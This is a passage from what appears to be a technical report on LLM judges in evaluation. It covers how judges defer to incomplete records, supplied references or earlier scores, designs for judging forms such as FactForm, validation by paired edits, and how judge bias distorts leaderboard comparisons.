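With a complete record, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 faults, and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. With only the texts, they caught 43, 46, 37 and 31 respectively. The models also mistook updates for replacements less often when they had the record. False alarms on the 48 decoys fell from 6 to 0 for Gemini, 8 to 0 for GPT-5.5, 9 to 4 for Claude and 6 to 0 for Gemma.

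Following the record therefore helped in both directions. But a simple program that looked up each citation would also have caught every fault, with no false alarms. An evaluator who tests a judge only with a complete record can't tell whether the judge reads the documents.

### At the gaps

The lookup program catches none of the gap faults, so a judge that catches one must have used the texts. This table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught. The last four columns use the same damaged record and differ only in how the prompt presents it.

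| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

When the "in force" line appeared, every judge missed some faults it had caught without the line, and none caught any new ones. The judges had the same two abstracts in both conditions, so a lack of evidence does not explain these misses. In 75 of the 77 misses with the line, the judge gave a pass without raising any objection, so the evaluator had almost no sign of trouble.

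The wording "no replacement recorded" is true of the damaged record, but it restored few catches, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A record can therefore mislead a judge without containing a false statement.

The damaged record hides a difference between systems. With that record, no judge wrongly called the successor outdated on more than one of the 48 controls, so a system that cites current standards is barely penalized. A system that cites obsolete standards also passes, so the two look equally good on those questions.

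### Presenting the record as unreliable

Two of the presentations changed most judges' behaviour. One labelled the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger. The other kept the heading "amendment record lookup" but warned that the record omitted some replacements. Under both, Gemini and GPT-5.5 recovered most or all of their lost catches. Claude returned to its text-only level, but it had lost only eight catches, so its recovery was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered at most five of its thirteen lost catches.

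The false alarms returned as well. These are the numbers of decoys, out of 48, that each judge wrongly called replaced or not yet published:

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | Unverified note | Warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was right about every decoy. The warning was about missing replacements, so it gave a careful judge some reason to look again, but no reason to find replacements where there were none. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two against each other. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar result for models reading sources that contain statistics. Prompts to check the numbers made some models trust impossible statistics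 less, but those models also trusted valid statistics less.

A warning is therefore not always an improvement. Suppose outdated citations and harmless updates are equally common, and missing an outdated citation is as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless update. On these counts, presenting the record as authoritative would produce fewer errors than providing the texts alone if the record lacked less than about a quarter of its links for Gemini, a third for GPT-5.5, and half for Claude and Gemma. These thresholds are rough because the counts are small, but a nearly complete record is clearly worth following.

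### A code for conflicts

The reply format gave the judges a fixed list of reasons, and none covered a disagreement between the record and the texts, so the format might have caused some of the silent passes. Shah and colleagues therefore ran the "in force" condition again with an extra reason code for cases where the record and the evidence disagreed or the judge could not confirm the document's status.

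Gemini used the code on 14 of the 24 gap faults, Gemma on three, GPT-5.5 on two and Claude on none. The judges almost never used it on correct answers. So Gemini had often detected the conflict but passed the answer when it had no way to report it. The missing code explains little of why the other judges failed to report the faults, although Claude's ordinary catches rose from 9 to 13 when the code was available. Even with the code, no judge matched its text-only performance. This run was exploratory, used only one wording and was added after the main results.

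### How stable the results are

A second random deletion of links also reduced the number of faults the judges caught. The two deletions shared 12 links, so together they cover 36 gap faults. Across these faults, the share caught fell by 81 percentage points for Gemini, 61 for GPT-5.5, 61 for Gemma and 31 for Claude, and again, no judge gained any catches.

The size of this effect for a single judge is much less certain. In the pilot, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 gap faults that it had caught from the texts, and Shah and colleagues might have concluded that it hardly deferred to the record. They attribute most of the change since the pilot to a different set of deleted links. Deleting different links could also change the ranking of the four judges. The results are also uncertain because the hosted judges answered each prompt only once.

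The judges may also have caught some faults by guessing from resemblance, so it is unclear how well they understood the texts. In 33 of the 48 replacements the two titles are nearly identical, and every decoy that a judge flagged also had a near-identical title. When the title had changed, GPT-5.5 still caught 13 of 15 faults from the texts, but Claude caught 7 and Gemma 2. A contract amendment often looks nothing like the contract, so judges might catch fewer faults there even without a faulty record, which would leave fewer catches for such a record to prevent.

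These results all come from one collection of technical standards, using abstracts instead of full documents. Shah and colleagues first tried Indian rooftop-solar regulations, but draw no conclusions from that part because human reviewers disagreed with the AI-built answer key on 18 of 60 cases. Random deletion also doesn't imitate the gaps in real records, which tend to lack particular kinds of entry, such as recent amendments.

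### Incomplete references, false assurances and earlier scores

An incomplete reference can also make a judge reject true statements. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a judge to find errors in news summaries. When the judge was given the article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When they added a correct reference summary written by a person, it wrongly flagged 70%. A short summary leaves out most of the article, and the judge apparently treated true sentences as unsupported because the reference didn't mention them, even though the article did. With the reference, the judge also caught more of the real errors, up from 84% to 93%, but this was not nearly enough to make up for the additional correct sentences it flagged.

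A judge with no source to consult must rely on memory to notice what the supplied evidence omits. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, checked a judge that saw only lists of acceptable answers. Of 624 answers, it judged 66 too strictly, mostly where the list was incomplete, and 5 too leniently.

Ma and colleagues produced a similar effect by truncating the judge's input so that it left out the source of a correct value but still showed a wrong value. The judges then scored the correct value above a wrong one only 40% to 49% of the time, compared with at least 92% when its source was visible. The three judges that were also given the full history did so at least 98% of the time. Judges with the truncated input could not have seen the error, so the remedy is to change their input.

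Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, used evidence that the models could verify. They asked models to audit C and C++ functions for security flaws, with notes from a program analyser. Some notes contained a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and others contained a false warning that an existing check was missing. One DeepSeek model detected 75% of real flaws when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False warnings raised its accuracy on sound functions from 67% with true notes to 79%, because it looked for the check and found it.

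This model disputed 80% of the false warnings in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When a separate prompt asked it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances. It had therefore missed the false assurances mainly because it didn't check them when answering. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and six of them were persuaded more by false assurances than by false warnings.

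Judges' grades also shift towards earlier scores they are shown. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, sometimes after seeing a "prior score" drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight gave lower grades when they saw one. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Because every prior score was a fail, the experiment can't show whether a high score would raise grades. The prompts with a prior score also included an attempt number, which may have contributed to the lower grades.

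The same study tested category labels with GPT-4.1, on 222 business messages that another model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 chose the right category for 21.6% of the messages when it didn't see the wrong label and 11.3% when it did. An instruction to disregard the earlier judgement removed the loss of accuracy on a second set of messages, but didn't help on the one summarisation task where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it.

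### Why judges override a false reference but follow a faulty record

Many judges in Lee and colleagues' swapped-reference test overrode a false reference they should have followed, while judges in Shah and colleagues' test followed a faulty record they should have questioned. The two tests differ in the models, the subject, the prompt and the kind of evidence, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

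Newer models may follow supplied evidence more closely, which is correct in the first test and harmful in the second. GPT-5 followed nearly all the false references, and GPT-5.5 failed to catch 15 of the 24 gap faults. But Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that appeared in both studies, overrode many absurd references in one and was swayed by a damaged record in the other. In Shah and colleagues' pilot, it caught 22 of 24 gap faults without the record and only 9 after seeing it. The 22 catches are weak evidence of careful reading, since it flagged almost every old citation, but the record still changed its verdicts. Model generation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and nobody has tested it by running successive versions of one model through both tests.

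Lee and colleagues tested how strength of belief affects judges' trust in references, and found that judges overrode them more when the false answer was famous or absurd. For records, the evidence is indirect. Given only the citation, Gemini could give the right reason for just 11 of 24 faults. So on many items the record had to outweigh an inference from two abstracts, not a firm memory. A direct test would compare gap faults that a judge knows from memory with those it doesn't. Even strong knowledge doesn't always protect a model. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading legal citations could pull models away from correct beliefs, and that larger models were more inclined to rationalise the false authority.

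Shah and colleagues tested the effect of authority directly by changing the label and leaving the record unchanged, and the label mattered for three of their four judges. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) varied authority in multiple-choice questions by describing the source of a wrong answer as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, a Gemma model's adoption of the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6% and a Claude model's from 2.6% to 20.3%, while a GPT and a Qwen model hardly changed. Gemma was the most responsive model in this test but the least responsive in Shah and colleagues' test, so a judge's sensitivity to authority in one task doesn't reliably predict its sensitivity in another. Authority also can't explain why judges overrode the references, because the grading prompt called those references the "gold target".

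The form of the evidence may explain why judges trusted the status line, which is short and explicit, over a replacement they had to infer from two abstracts. Kumar and colleagues similarly suggest that their judge relied on the reference summary because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article. Neither study tested this by varying the length or position of the evidence. Some results count against form as a full explanation. Most judges were not misled by the unverified note, although it was just as short and prominent as the authoritative line. In two of the gap faults, the newer document's title showed that the old one was now "Historic", so there was little to infer, but Gemini still passed both answers under the "in force" line.

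*Assertion or omission.* Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" tested whether judges need a false assertion to be misled. The change made little difference, though 24 items are too few to reveal a small effect. What the evidence implies about the answer may matter more. Liu and Gao's results suggest that judges start checking when the evidence claims something is wrong and stop when it claims all is well, as "in force" does. A reference that contradicts the judge's own knowledge gives it a claim to dispute, much as a false warning does. Liu and Gao tested this only on code, so applying it to grading answers is conjecture. An evaluator could test it by adding false links to an amendment record, so that it lists current documents as replaced, and counting how many of those links the judge rejects after reading the texts.

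## Designing the judging task

Judges sometimes override a reference they should follow or accept a record they should question. A single pass-or-fail question hides both faults, because the verdict doesn't show what the judge relied on. An evaluator can do better by splitting the task into smaller questions with fixed answers and using a program for whatever doesn't need a language model.

### Naming the authoritative evidence

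The instructions should begin by stating which evidence takes precedence. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), which trains models as judges, uses a prompt that states that the reference answer is always correct. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, gives its judge a reference answer and the conversation that the assistant had to recall. Its prompt defines the conversation as the ground truth and the reference as only a hint. Either rule can work, depending on the material. If a judge receives both kinds of evidence without a ranking, it has to choose its own and may not rank them the same way on every item.

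The instruction should name the authoritative document and its date. It should also describe the document's reliability accurately, since presenting a record as an unverified note brought back false alarms on items where the record was right. Even a clear instruction has limited effect. Forbidding outside knowledge only partly helped GPT-4o in Lee and colleagues' test, and *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that a similar instruction didn't help models write text from data that contradicted their own knowledge. The rest of the design should therefore depend as little as possible on the judge following instructions.

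### Separate verdicts and a report of conflict

The judge should give separate verdicts on whether the answer agrees with the authoritative evidence and whether it is true. It is safer to get each verdict in its own call. The call about agreement needs only the question, the answer and the authoritative evidence. The call about truth also needs independent facts, such as a current guideline or a checked note. If those facts were included in the agreement call, they could make an unsupported addition look supported, as probably happened in Qi and colleagues' test.

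*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) similarly scores how a system answers separately from whether its answer agrees with the reference. A second judge model regraded 400 responses without seeing the original grades. The two judges agreed on 88.25% of the verdicts about answering behaviour (kappa 0.752) and 90.50% of those about the reference (kappa 0.792). So two judges can apply such a form consistently, although they could also agree on a wrong verdict because they share a mistaken belief.

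In the call about truth, the evaluator should also ask whether the authoritative evidence contradicts anything else the judge has seen. A report of conflict must not change the verdict on agreement. The evaluator can't assume that a blank field means there is no conflict, because only one of four judges made much use of a conflict code when *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* offered one. Comparing the two verdicts provides a second check. If an answer is judged to agree with the evidence but be false, or to contradict the evidence but be true, either the evidence or one of the verdicts is faulty.

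### Reasons from a closed list

A judge that fails an answer should choose its reason from a fixed list. The judges in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* could object that a document had been replaced, was not yet published or did not apply, that the content was wrong or unsupported, or that there was some other problem. Fixed reasons let a program count each kind of error. They also remind the judge which standard to apply, because a list for the agreement verdict can leave out "untrue" and "harmful", GPT-4o's grounds for failing the toothache answer.

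A judge could still fail an answer for being untrue and record the closest permitted reason instead. The form can make this visible by requiring the judge to quote the conflicting words from the answer and the evidence. When GPT-4o failed the answer "Bing Russell" against a reference of "Bing Russell", it would have had no conflicting words to quote. Nobody seems to have tested whether this requirement changes verdicts, but it would at least make bad ones easy to find.

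An evaluator with time to check only some of a judge's verdicts should start with the catch-all category for errors. *FutureBench* (2026) gives systems a false passage and sorts their answers into four classes: *Reject* for abstaining, *Stick* for keeping to the true answer, *Follow* for adopting the false one, and *Wrong* for other errors. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the answers, and GPT-5.1 checked 50 from each class. It confirmed all the *Stick* labels, 98% of *Reject*, 90% of *Follow* and 80% of *Wrong*.

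### Settling clear matches by rule

Many answers match the reference so plainly that a rule can grade them without a model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) grades mathematics answers with a rule first and calls a model only when the rule marks an answer incorrect. This raised the pass rate for correct answers by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of the answers that passed were correct.

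The order makes sense because strict matching tends to reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones. In a pilot by Feng and colleagues, exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers but accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which passed any answer containing the reference, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. Strict matching can therefore safely be used to pass answers, but not to fail them.

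*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) does let rules mark answers wrong, but under tighter control. Each rule is a piece of code that returns correct, incorrect or "abstain", and a model grades the answer only if every rule abstains. Rules need to be able to abstain because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. For example, 1 + 3.14 is acceptable for 1 + π in a problem about rounded values but not in an exact one. A new rule enters the library only if it causes no new errors on a pool of 5,000 labelled examples. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the fallback, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 93.05%, compared with 91.29% for the model and its prompt alone, and the rules cut model calls by 32.13%.

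A rule also helps on conflict items because it compares the answer only with the reference. If both are "45 days", the answer passes, even if an LLM judge would recall 30. This would prevent GPT-4o's most common error in the swapped-reference test, which was failing answers that repeated a false reference. However, the answers in that test were full sentences, so the name or number would have to be extracted first, and a model doing the extraction could make errors.

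### A judging form and a worked item

Before the judge sees any answers, the evaluator names the authoritative evidence, collects the independent facts and decides which verdict counts towards the score. The form itself can be short:

| Field | Permitted entries |
|---|---|
| Answer given | One answer; several with no choice between them; none |
| Agreement with the authoritative evidence | Agrees; contradicts; nothing to compare |
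| Truth, by the independent facts | True; false; nothing to check; cannot tell |
| Conflict between sources | None seen; yes, with a quotation from each |
| Reason for an adverse verdict | Different value; unsupported addition; question left open; other |

Suppose that on 1 December a customer asks a shop's assistant how long they have to return a coat bought that day for a refund. The shop's new policy, in force since 1 November, allows 45 days. Two older public pages say 30, and the judge learned that figure in training. Three systems receive all three documents. A answers 45 days, B answers 30 days, and C replies that the sources differ, with some giving 30 days and others 45. The evaluator names the new policy as authoritative and has confirmed with the shop that it applies. A correctly completed form looks like this:

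| Field | A: "45 days" | B: "30 days" | C: "The sources differ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer given | One | One | Several, no choice |
| Agreement with the policy | Agrees | Contradicts | Nothing to compare |
| Truth | True | False | Nothing to check |
| Conflict between sources | Yes: 45 and 30 | Yes: 45 and 30 | Yes: 45 and 30 |
| Reason | None needed | Different value | Question left open |

Without using a model, a rule can check whether A agrees with the policy. The looser rule, which passes any answer containing the reference, would wrongly pass C as well, because C mentions 45.

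The evaluator's choice of standard then determines the scores:

| Standard | A: "45 days" | B: "30 days" | C: "The sources differ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the new policy | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Agreement with an answer key copied from an older page | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Truth on 1 December | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Report of all the sources, with none ranked above the others | Fail | Fail | Pass |

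C's statement accurately describes the documents, but it doesn't tell the customer how long they have. It would be the best answer if nobody could establish which page was current. Here a dated policy shows which page is current, so C should have said that the newer figure applies.

The form needs separate verdicts on whether an answer agrees with the evidence and whether it is true, as the outdated answer key shows. A contradicts that key but is true, while B agrees with it but is false and would have won under a single verdict. When the two verdicts differ in either way, the evaluator should check the key, correct it and regrade all three systems.

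A program should compute the score from the completed fields. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), models worked through invented intake protocols of 4 to 96 questions. A model combined with a program that applied the rules reached the right decision in all 770 runs. A model that applied the rules itself was right in 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. The judge fills in only five fields, so the gain in accuracy would probably be small. The larger benefit is that the evaluator can recompute the scores from a different recorded verdict without calling the judge again.

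### Fact-grounded form grading

Feng and colleagues developed a form of this kind, FactForm, for evaluators who want to score short answers for truth but have only a list of reference answers. FactForm accepts answers that match the list and checks the rest against independent facts. A match usually means that the answer is right, because the list was compiled from correct answers, but a mismatch can mean either that the answer is wrong or that the list is incomplete or out of date.

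Labels based on reference answers can differ substantially from factual correctness, as they do in EVOUNA, a dataset of answers from five systems to questions from two public datasets. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the sampled answers labelled correct are factually wrong, while about 30% of those labelled incorrect are factually right. During development, they found 26 answers that were labelled incorrect but that their annotators judged true. LLM judges that saw only the references gave these answers mean scores of 0.291 to 0.339 on a scale from 0 to 1, while judges that also received retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780. Because the 26 answers were selected as cases where the references had failed, these scores show how much retrieved facts can help in such cases, not how accurate the judges were overall.

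FactForm grades an answer in three steps:

1. A model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone, and a second call condenses the results into a short factual note. The same note serves every answer to that question.
2. The judge records whether the answer commits to one thing and whether that matches a reference. If it doesn't match, the judge records whether the note supports it, contradicts it or is silent. The judge uses its own knowledge only when the answer differs from every reference and the note is silent.
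3. A program looks up the score.

| What the form records | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates with no choice | 0.25 |
| Match with a reference | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Note silent, answer less precise than the references | 0.85 |
| Note silent, answer gives only some of the items requested | 0.6 |
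| Note silent, answer different: the judge thinks it correct, is unsure, or thinks it incorrect | 0.75, 0.5 or 0 |

If the answer says something false about what the question asks, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The judge also estimates the probability *h* that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and the final score is 0.9 times the form's score plus 0.1 times *h*.

To test FactForm, Feng and colleagues scored 998 new answers and had people label 400 of them by looking up the facts. They measured balanced error, which is the average of two numbers: the mean score given to wrong answers and the mean shortfall from 1 on right ones. FactForm's balanced error was 0.077. The best of eight other graders, an LLM judge given only the references, had 0.112. FactForm did better because it rejected fewer correct answers (a shortfall of 0.082 against 0.198), although it was more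 lenient with wrong answers, giving them 0.073 on average against 0.027.

FactForm's added complexity isn't worthwhile when the references are complete. On answers that EVOUNA marked correct, the simpler judge had a lower balanced error than FactForm (0.192 versus 0.244). FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer as a judge that saw only the references. Its advantage in balanced error disappeared when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge.

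Accepting any answer that matches the reference works when references are incomplete but is riskier when they are outdated. Suppose the shop's answer key still gives 30 days and the note, drawn from the new policy, gives 45. System A's answer doesn't match the key, but the note supports it, so it scores 1 on the form. System B's answer matches the key and also scores 1. Only the check for false statements could lower B's score, and a judge that follows the form step by step may not apply that check to an answer it has just accepted. An evaluator who knows that facts have changed should therefore check matching answers too. If the standard is instead agreement with the references, an answer that doesn't match fails and no note is needed.

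Writing the note from the question alone prevents the answer from shaping its own evidence. Ma and colleagues showed this risk when they tested judges on values that an AI agent had passed to other software. For 59 wrong values, they gave the judges excerpts from the task history around each place where the value occurred, so the excerpts contained the value whether or not it was right. Three of the four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values, while the fourth and largest accepted only two.

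### Grading by the judge's own answer

When an evaluator has no reference answer, the judge can write one. The judge answers the question, and a second prompt then presents that answer as the reference for grading other systems. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this self-reference in *Do Before You Judge*. They tested eleven models as judges on 21 tasks, including mathematics, multiple-choice questions and creative writing.

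Lin and colleagues tested whether a model that can answer a question can also judge other answers to it. With ordinary step-by-step judging, the two abilities were only weakly correlated. After controlling for whether the graded answer was right, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of model and dataset that they report in detail, and never above 0.5. With self-reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations.

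The correlation also rises when the judge misgrades answers to questions it gets wrong itself, so a higher correlation doesn't mean better judging. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, self-reference beat step-by-step judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets, and they warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong may mark a system's correct answer as wrong.

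The method is the wrong choice for conflict items because it makes the judge's memory the standard. In the shop example, the judge would write "30 days", then fail A and pass B. Its errors would also favour systems with a similar memory. Some judges already show a similar bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs, and those of related models, higher than human quality ratings could explain.

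If the documents contain the answer, a better substitute is a reference that a model derives from them. In Ma and colleagues' study, a separate model wrote the references without being given the value under test. In a controlled test where the judge's own input left out the source of the correct value, judges with these references ranked a correct value above a wrong one at least 98% of the time. Such a reference can still be wrong, and the judges followed it when it was, so the model that writes it should cite the passage it used, and the evaluator should check a sample of the references.

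### Training judges on conflict examples

A developer could train a judge to follow the reference even when it contradicts the model's knowledge, instead of working around that knowledge. Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on examples where the right verdict requires this, but they did not try it. There seems to be no published swapped-reference test of a judge trained this way.

Existing methods for training judges don't reliably teach them to prefer a supplied reference over their own knowledge. *JudgeLM* (2023) mixed examples with and without reference answers, so that the judge would use a reference when it had one and its own knowledge otherwise. But if the training references are true, a judge can reach the right verdicts from memory and never learn to prefer the reference.

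The most closely related encouraging result comes from *RAGognizer* (2026), a model fine-tuned to detect claims that a supplied text doesn't support. When the text contradicted what the model had learned in training, its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random faulty item above a random sound one) was 93.81%, close to that of specialised fact-checking models such as MiniCheck-7B. Without any text, its AUROC fell to 69.26%. A fine-tuned detector can therefore work well under conflict, but detecting unsupported claims is a narrower task than grading against a reference, and the result doesn't show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

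Fine-tuning a judge also carries risks. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studied models that answer questions from counterfactual premises. Simple fine-tuning taught them shortcuts or damaged their knowledge, and they still either ignored the premise or relied on it too heavily. A judge that learned to accept every reference would do well on a swapped-reference test but fail to detect that an answer key had shifted by a row. Damaged knowledge would also make the judge worse at deciding whether an answer is true.

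Since the form uses separate calls, a developer could limit this risk by training one model to judge agreement and using another without this training to judge truth and conflict. The training examples should cover all four combinations of true or false references with matching or contradicting answers. Otherwise the model could succeed by always relying on its memory or by always passing the answer.

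### Validating the judge with paired edits

A finished judge needs a test on the exact form and prompts it will use. One good method is to edit an item slightly and see whether the verdict responds as it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define two measures for this. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on item x and Tx is the item after an edit, then

S = probability that J(x) = J(Tx), over edits that should leave the verdict alone

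R = probability that J(x) ≠ J(Tx), over edits that should change it

S is the judge's *invariance* and R its *sensitivity*. A judge needs both, since one that passes everything has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has perfect sensitivity but no invariance. Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on the criterion, not on the size of the edit. Making a sentence more formal shouldn't affect a verdict on accuracy, but it may affect one on tone.

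Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. One model edited the claims, another checked the edits, and three people decided whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original. Reordering clauses should not change the verdict, but changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" should. The judges gave graded scores, and Chen and colleagues chose each judge's cut-off so that its invariance, the share of harmless edits that left its verdict unchanged, was at least 0.90. Invariance averaged 0.945, but sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits that changed the verdict, averaged only 0.319.

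Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so leading models may do better. Subtle overstatement is also harder to notice than a changed number. The judges noticed edits that made a claim cover more cases (0.383) more often than edits that only made it more confident, such as removing "may" (0.262).

People have to confirm what each edit does. Chen and colleagues meant some edits only to add length, but the model that generated them added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In the first batch, annotators judged that the padding had changed the claim in 67% of the padded sentences. The researchers filtered out such phrases, but the annotators still disagreed about whether longer wording changed a claim, so the researchers left both kinds of lengthening edit out of the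 final results.

For a judge that checks answers against evidence, the edits should alter the evidence as well as the answer. Starting from system A's correct answer in the shop example, the two verdicts should respond as follows:

| Edit | Verdict on agreement | Verdict on truth |
|---|---|---|
| "45 days" becomes "You have 45 days to get a refund" | Stays | Stays |
| "45 days" becomes "30 days" | Changes | Changes |
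| The policy in the prompt says 60 days; the independent facts still say 45 | Changes | Stays |
| The independent facts say 60 days; the policy in the prompt still says 45 | Stays | Changes |

The evaluator needs to edit the policy as well as the answer. A judge that ignores the policy and relies on a remembered figure of 30 days would still change its verdict when the answer changed, but both verdicts would be wrong. Changing the policy shows that the judge is ignoring it, because the verdict stays the same. The evaluator should therefore record whether each verdict is correct as well as whether it changed, and should report error rates separately for conflict items. Those rates are also the starting point for correcting the scores statistically.

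## Measuring judge bias and its effect on leaderboards

Readers of a leaderboard see the systems' scores but not the judge's errors, so they can mistake a fault in the judge for a fault in the systems. Kochelka and colleagues' September 2026 experiment, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, shows how easily this happens. They tested whether models write less faithfully to the data in a prompt when the data contradict their prior knowledge.

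The researchers wrote facts about Czech and Slovak people, places and events as short data entries, each with a subject, a relation and an object. To make counterfactual versions, they swapped in other real entities of the same type. One version, for example, dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 instead of 1620. Nine models turned the entries into sentences in four languages, and an LLM judge scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the data. The researchers instructed the judge to treat the data as true, however implausible.

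With Kimi K3 as the judge, sentences written from counterfactual data scored 0.049 points lower on average than sentences written from the matching factual data. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the penalty was 0.177 points, more than three times as large. Both judges scored the same sentences, so the difference between the penalties isn't due to the models that wrote them.

DeepSeek's list of specific errors would have made the larger penalty look convincing. When large models took the data to be counterfactual, DeepSeek reported unsupported information in 10.7% of their sentences, compared with 3.2% when they took the data to be factual. Kimi's figures were 0.7% and 0.6%. Someone who used only DeepSeek would have concluded that large models invent far more when they disbelieve their input. (Some of the models' errors were real. Llama 4 Scout changed the battle's date back to 1620.)

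Even the small penalty in Kimi's scores may come partly from the judge's own bias. People also scored 648 of the sentences, and Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points on factual input but only 0.16 on counterfactual input. This is a bias of 0.19 points toward factual input, about four times the penalty measured using Kimi's scores. There may still be a real penalty, because Kochelka and colleagues deliberately included many poor sentences in the human-scored sample, and the judge's bias may be different on ordinary sentences.

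The cause of the bias is still unclear, and the evidence doesn't support the explanation that the judges marked down sentences they identified as false. Kimi gave lower scores to sentences it classified as counterfactual than to those it classified as factual (4.05 and 4.38), but people's scores for the same two groups differed by more (3.77 and 4.33). DeepSeek often missed the false facts, classifying 45% of the counterfactual sentences as factual.

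DeepSeek came within one point of the human score 81% of the time on the sample used to tune its instructions, so overall agreement with people wouldn't have exposed the problem. To find it, an evaluator has to compare the judge with people separately for each kind of item.

### How judge error changes a comparison

The same bias can distort a comparison between systems that do well on different kinds of item. If the judge passes or fails each answer, its error rates determine the size of the distortion.

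Let w be the share of the benchmark that one kind of item makes up, and let a and b be the shares of system A's and system B's answers to those items that really meet the standard. The judge has a true acceptance rate t and a false acceptance rate f on that kind of item. It passes t of A's good answers and f of A's bad ones, so A's judged pass rate is

t × a + f × (1 − a) = f + (t − f) × a

B's judged pass rate is f + (t − f) × b. Subtracting one from the other removes the first f, and adding up the kinds of item gives

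judged difference = sum over kinds of w × (t − f) × (a − b)

Statisticians call t − f *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often, and negative for a judge that passes bad answers more often than good ones.

If J is the same for every kind of item, the judged difference between two systems is the real difference multiplied by J, so their order is right as long as J is positive. If J varies, the kinds of item the judge grades badly get too little weight, which can reverse the order when each system is better at a different kind.

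### A worked case

Suppose 20% of a benchmark's items are conflict items, and an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the supplied evidence. System A is much better at following evidence that contradicts common knowledge, and System B is slightly better at everything else.

| Kind of item | Share | A meets the standard | B meets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict items | 20% | 95% | 60% |
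| Other items | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| All items | 100% | 91.0% | 85.6% |

A's real lead is 0.20 × 35 − 0.80 × 2 = 5.4 points. The next table shows how that lead would change under three sets of acceptance rates from Lee and colleagues' swapped-reference test on NQ-Open. The table uses the rates with false references for conflict items and the rates with true references for the rest.

| Judge and kind of false reference | Conflict items: t and f | Other items: t and f | A's score | B's score | Judged leader |
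|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, random | 26.8%, 8.3% | 94.5%, 1.5% | 73.3% | 73.5% | B by 0.2 |
| GPT-4o, plausible | 71.2%, 3.4% | 94.7%, 1.0% | 81.8% | 78.6% | A by 3.2 |
| GPT-5, random | 98.7%, 7.4% | 99.7%, 2.9% | 90.8% | 86.0% | A by 4.8 |

In the first row, J is 0.185 on conflict items and 0.930 on the others. A's 35-point advantage on conflict items therefore adds only 0.20 × 0.185 × 35 = 1.3 points to its judged lead, while B's two-point advantage on the other items subtracts 0.80 × 0.930 × 2 = 1.5 points. On conflict items, the judge passes about 26% of A's answers, although 95% of A's answers agree with the evidence. A developer who trusted the 26% pass rate might try to fix a fault that A doesn't have.

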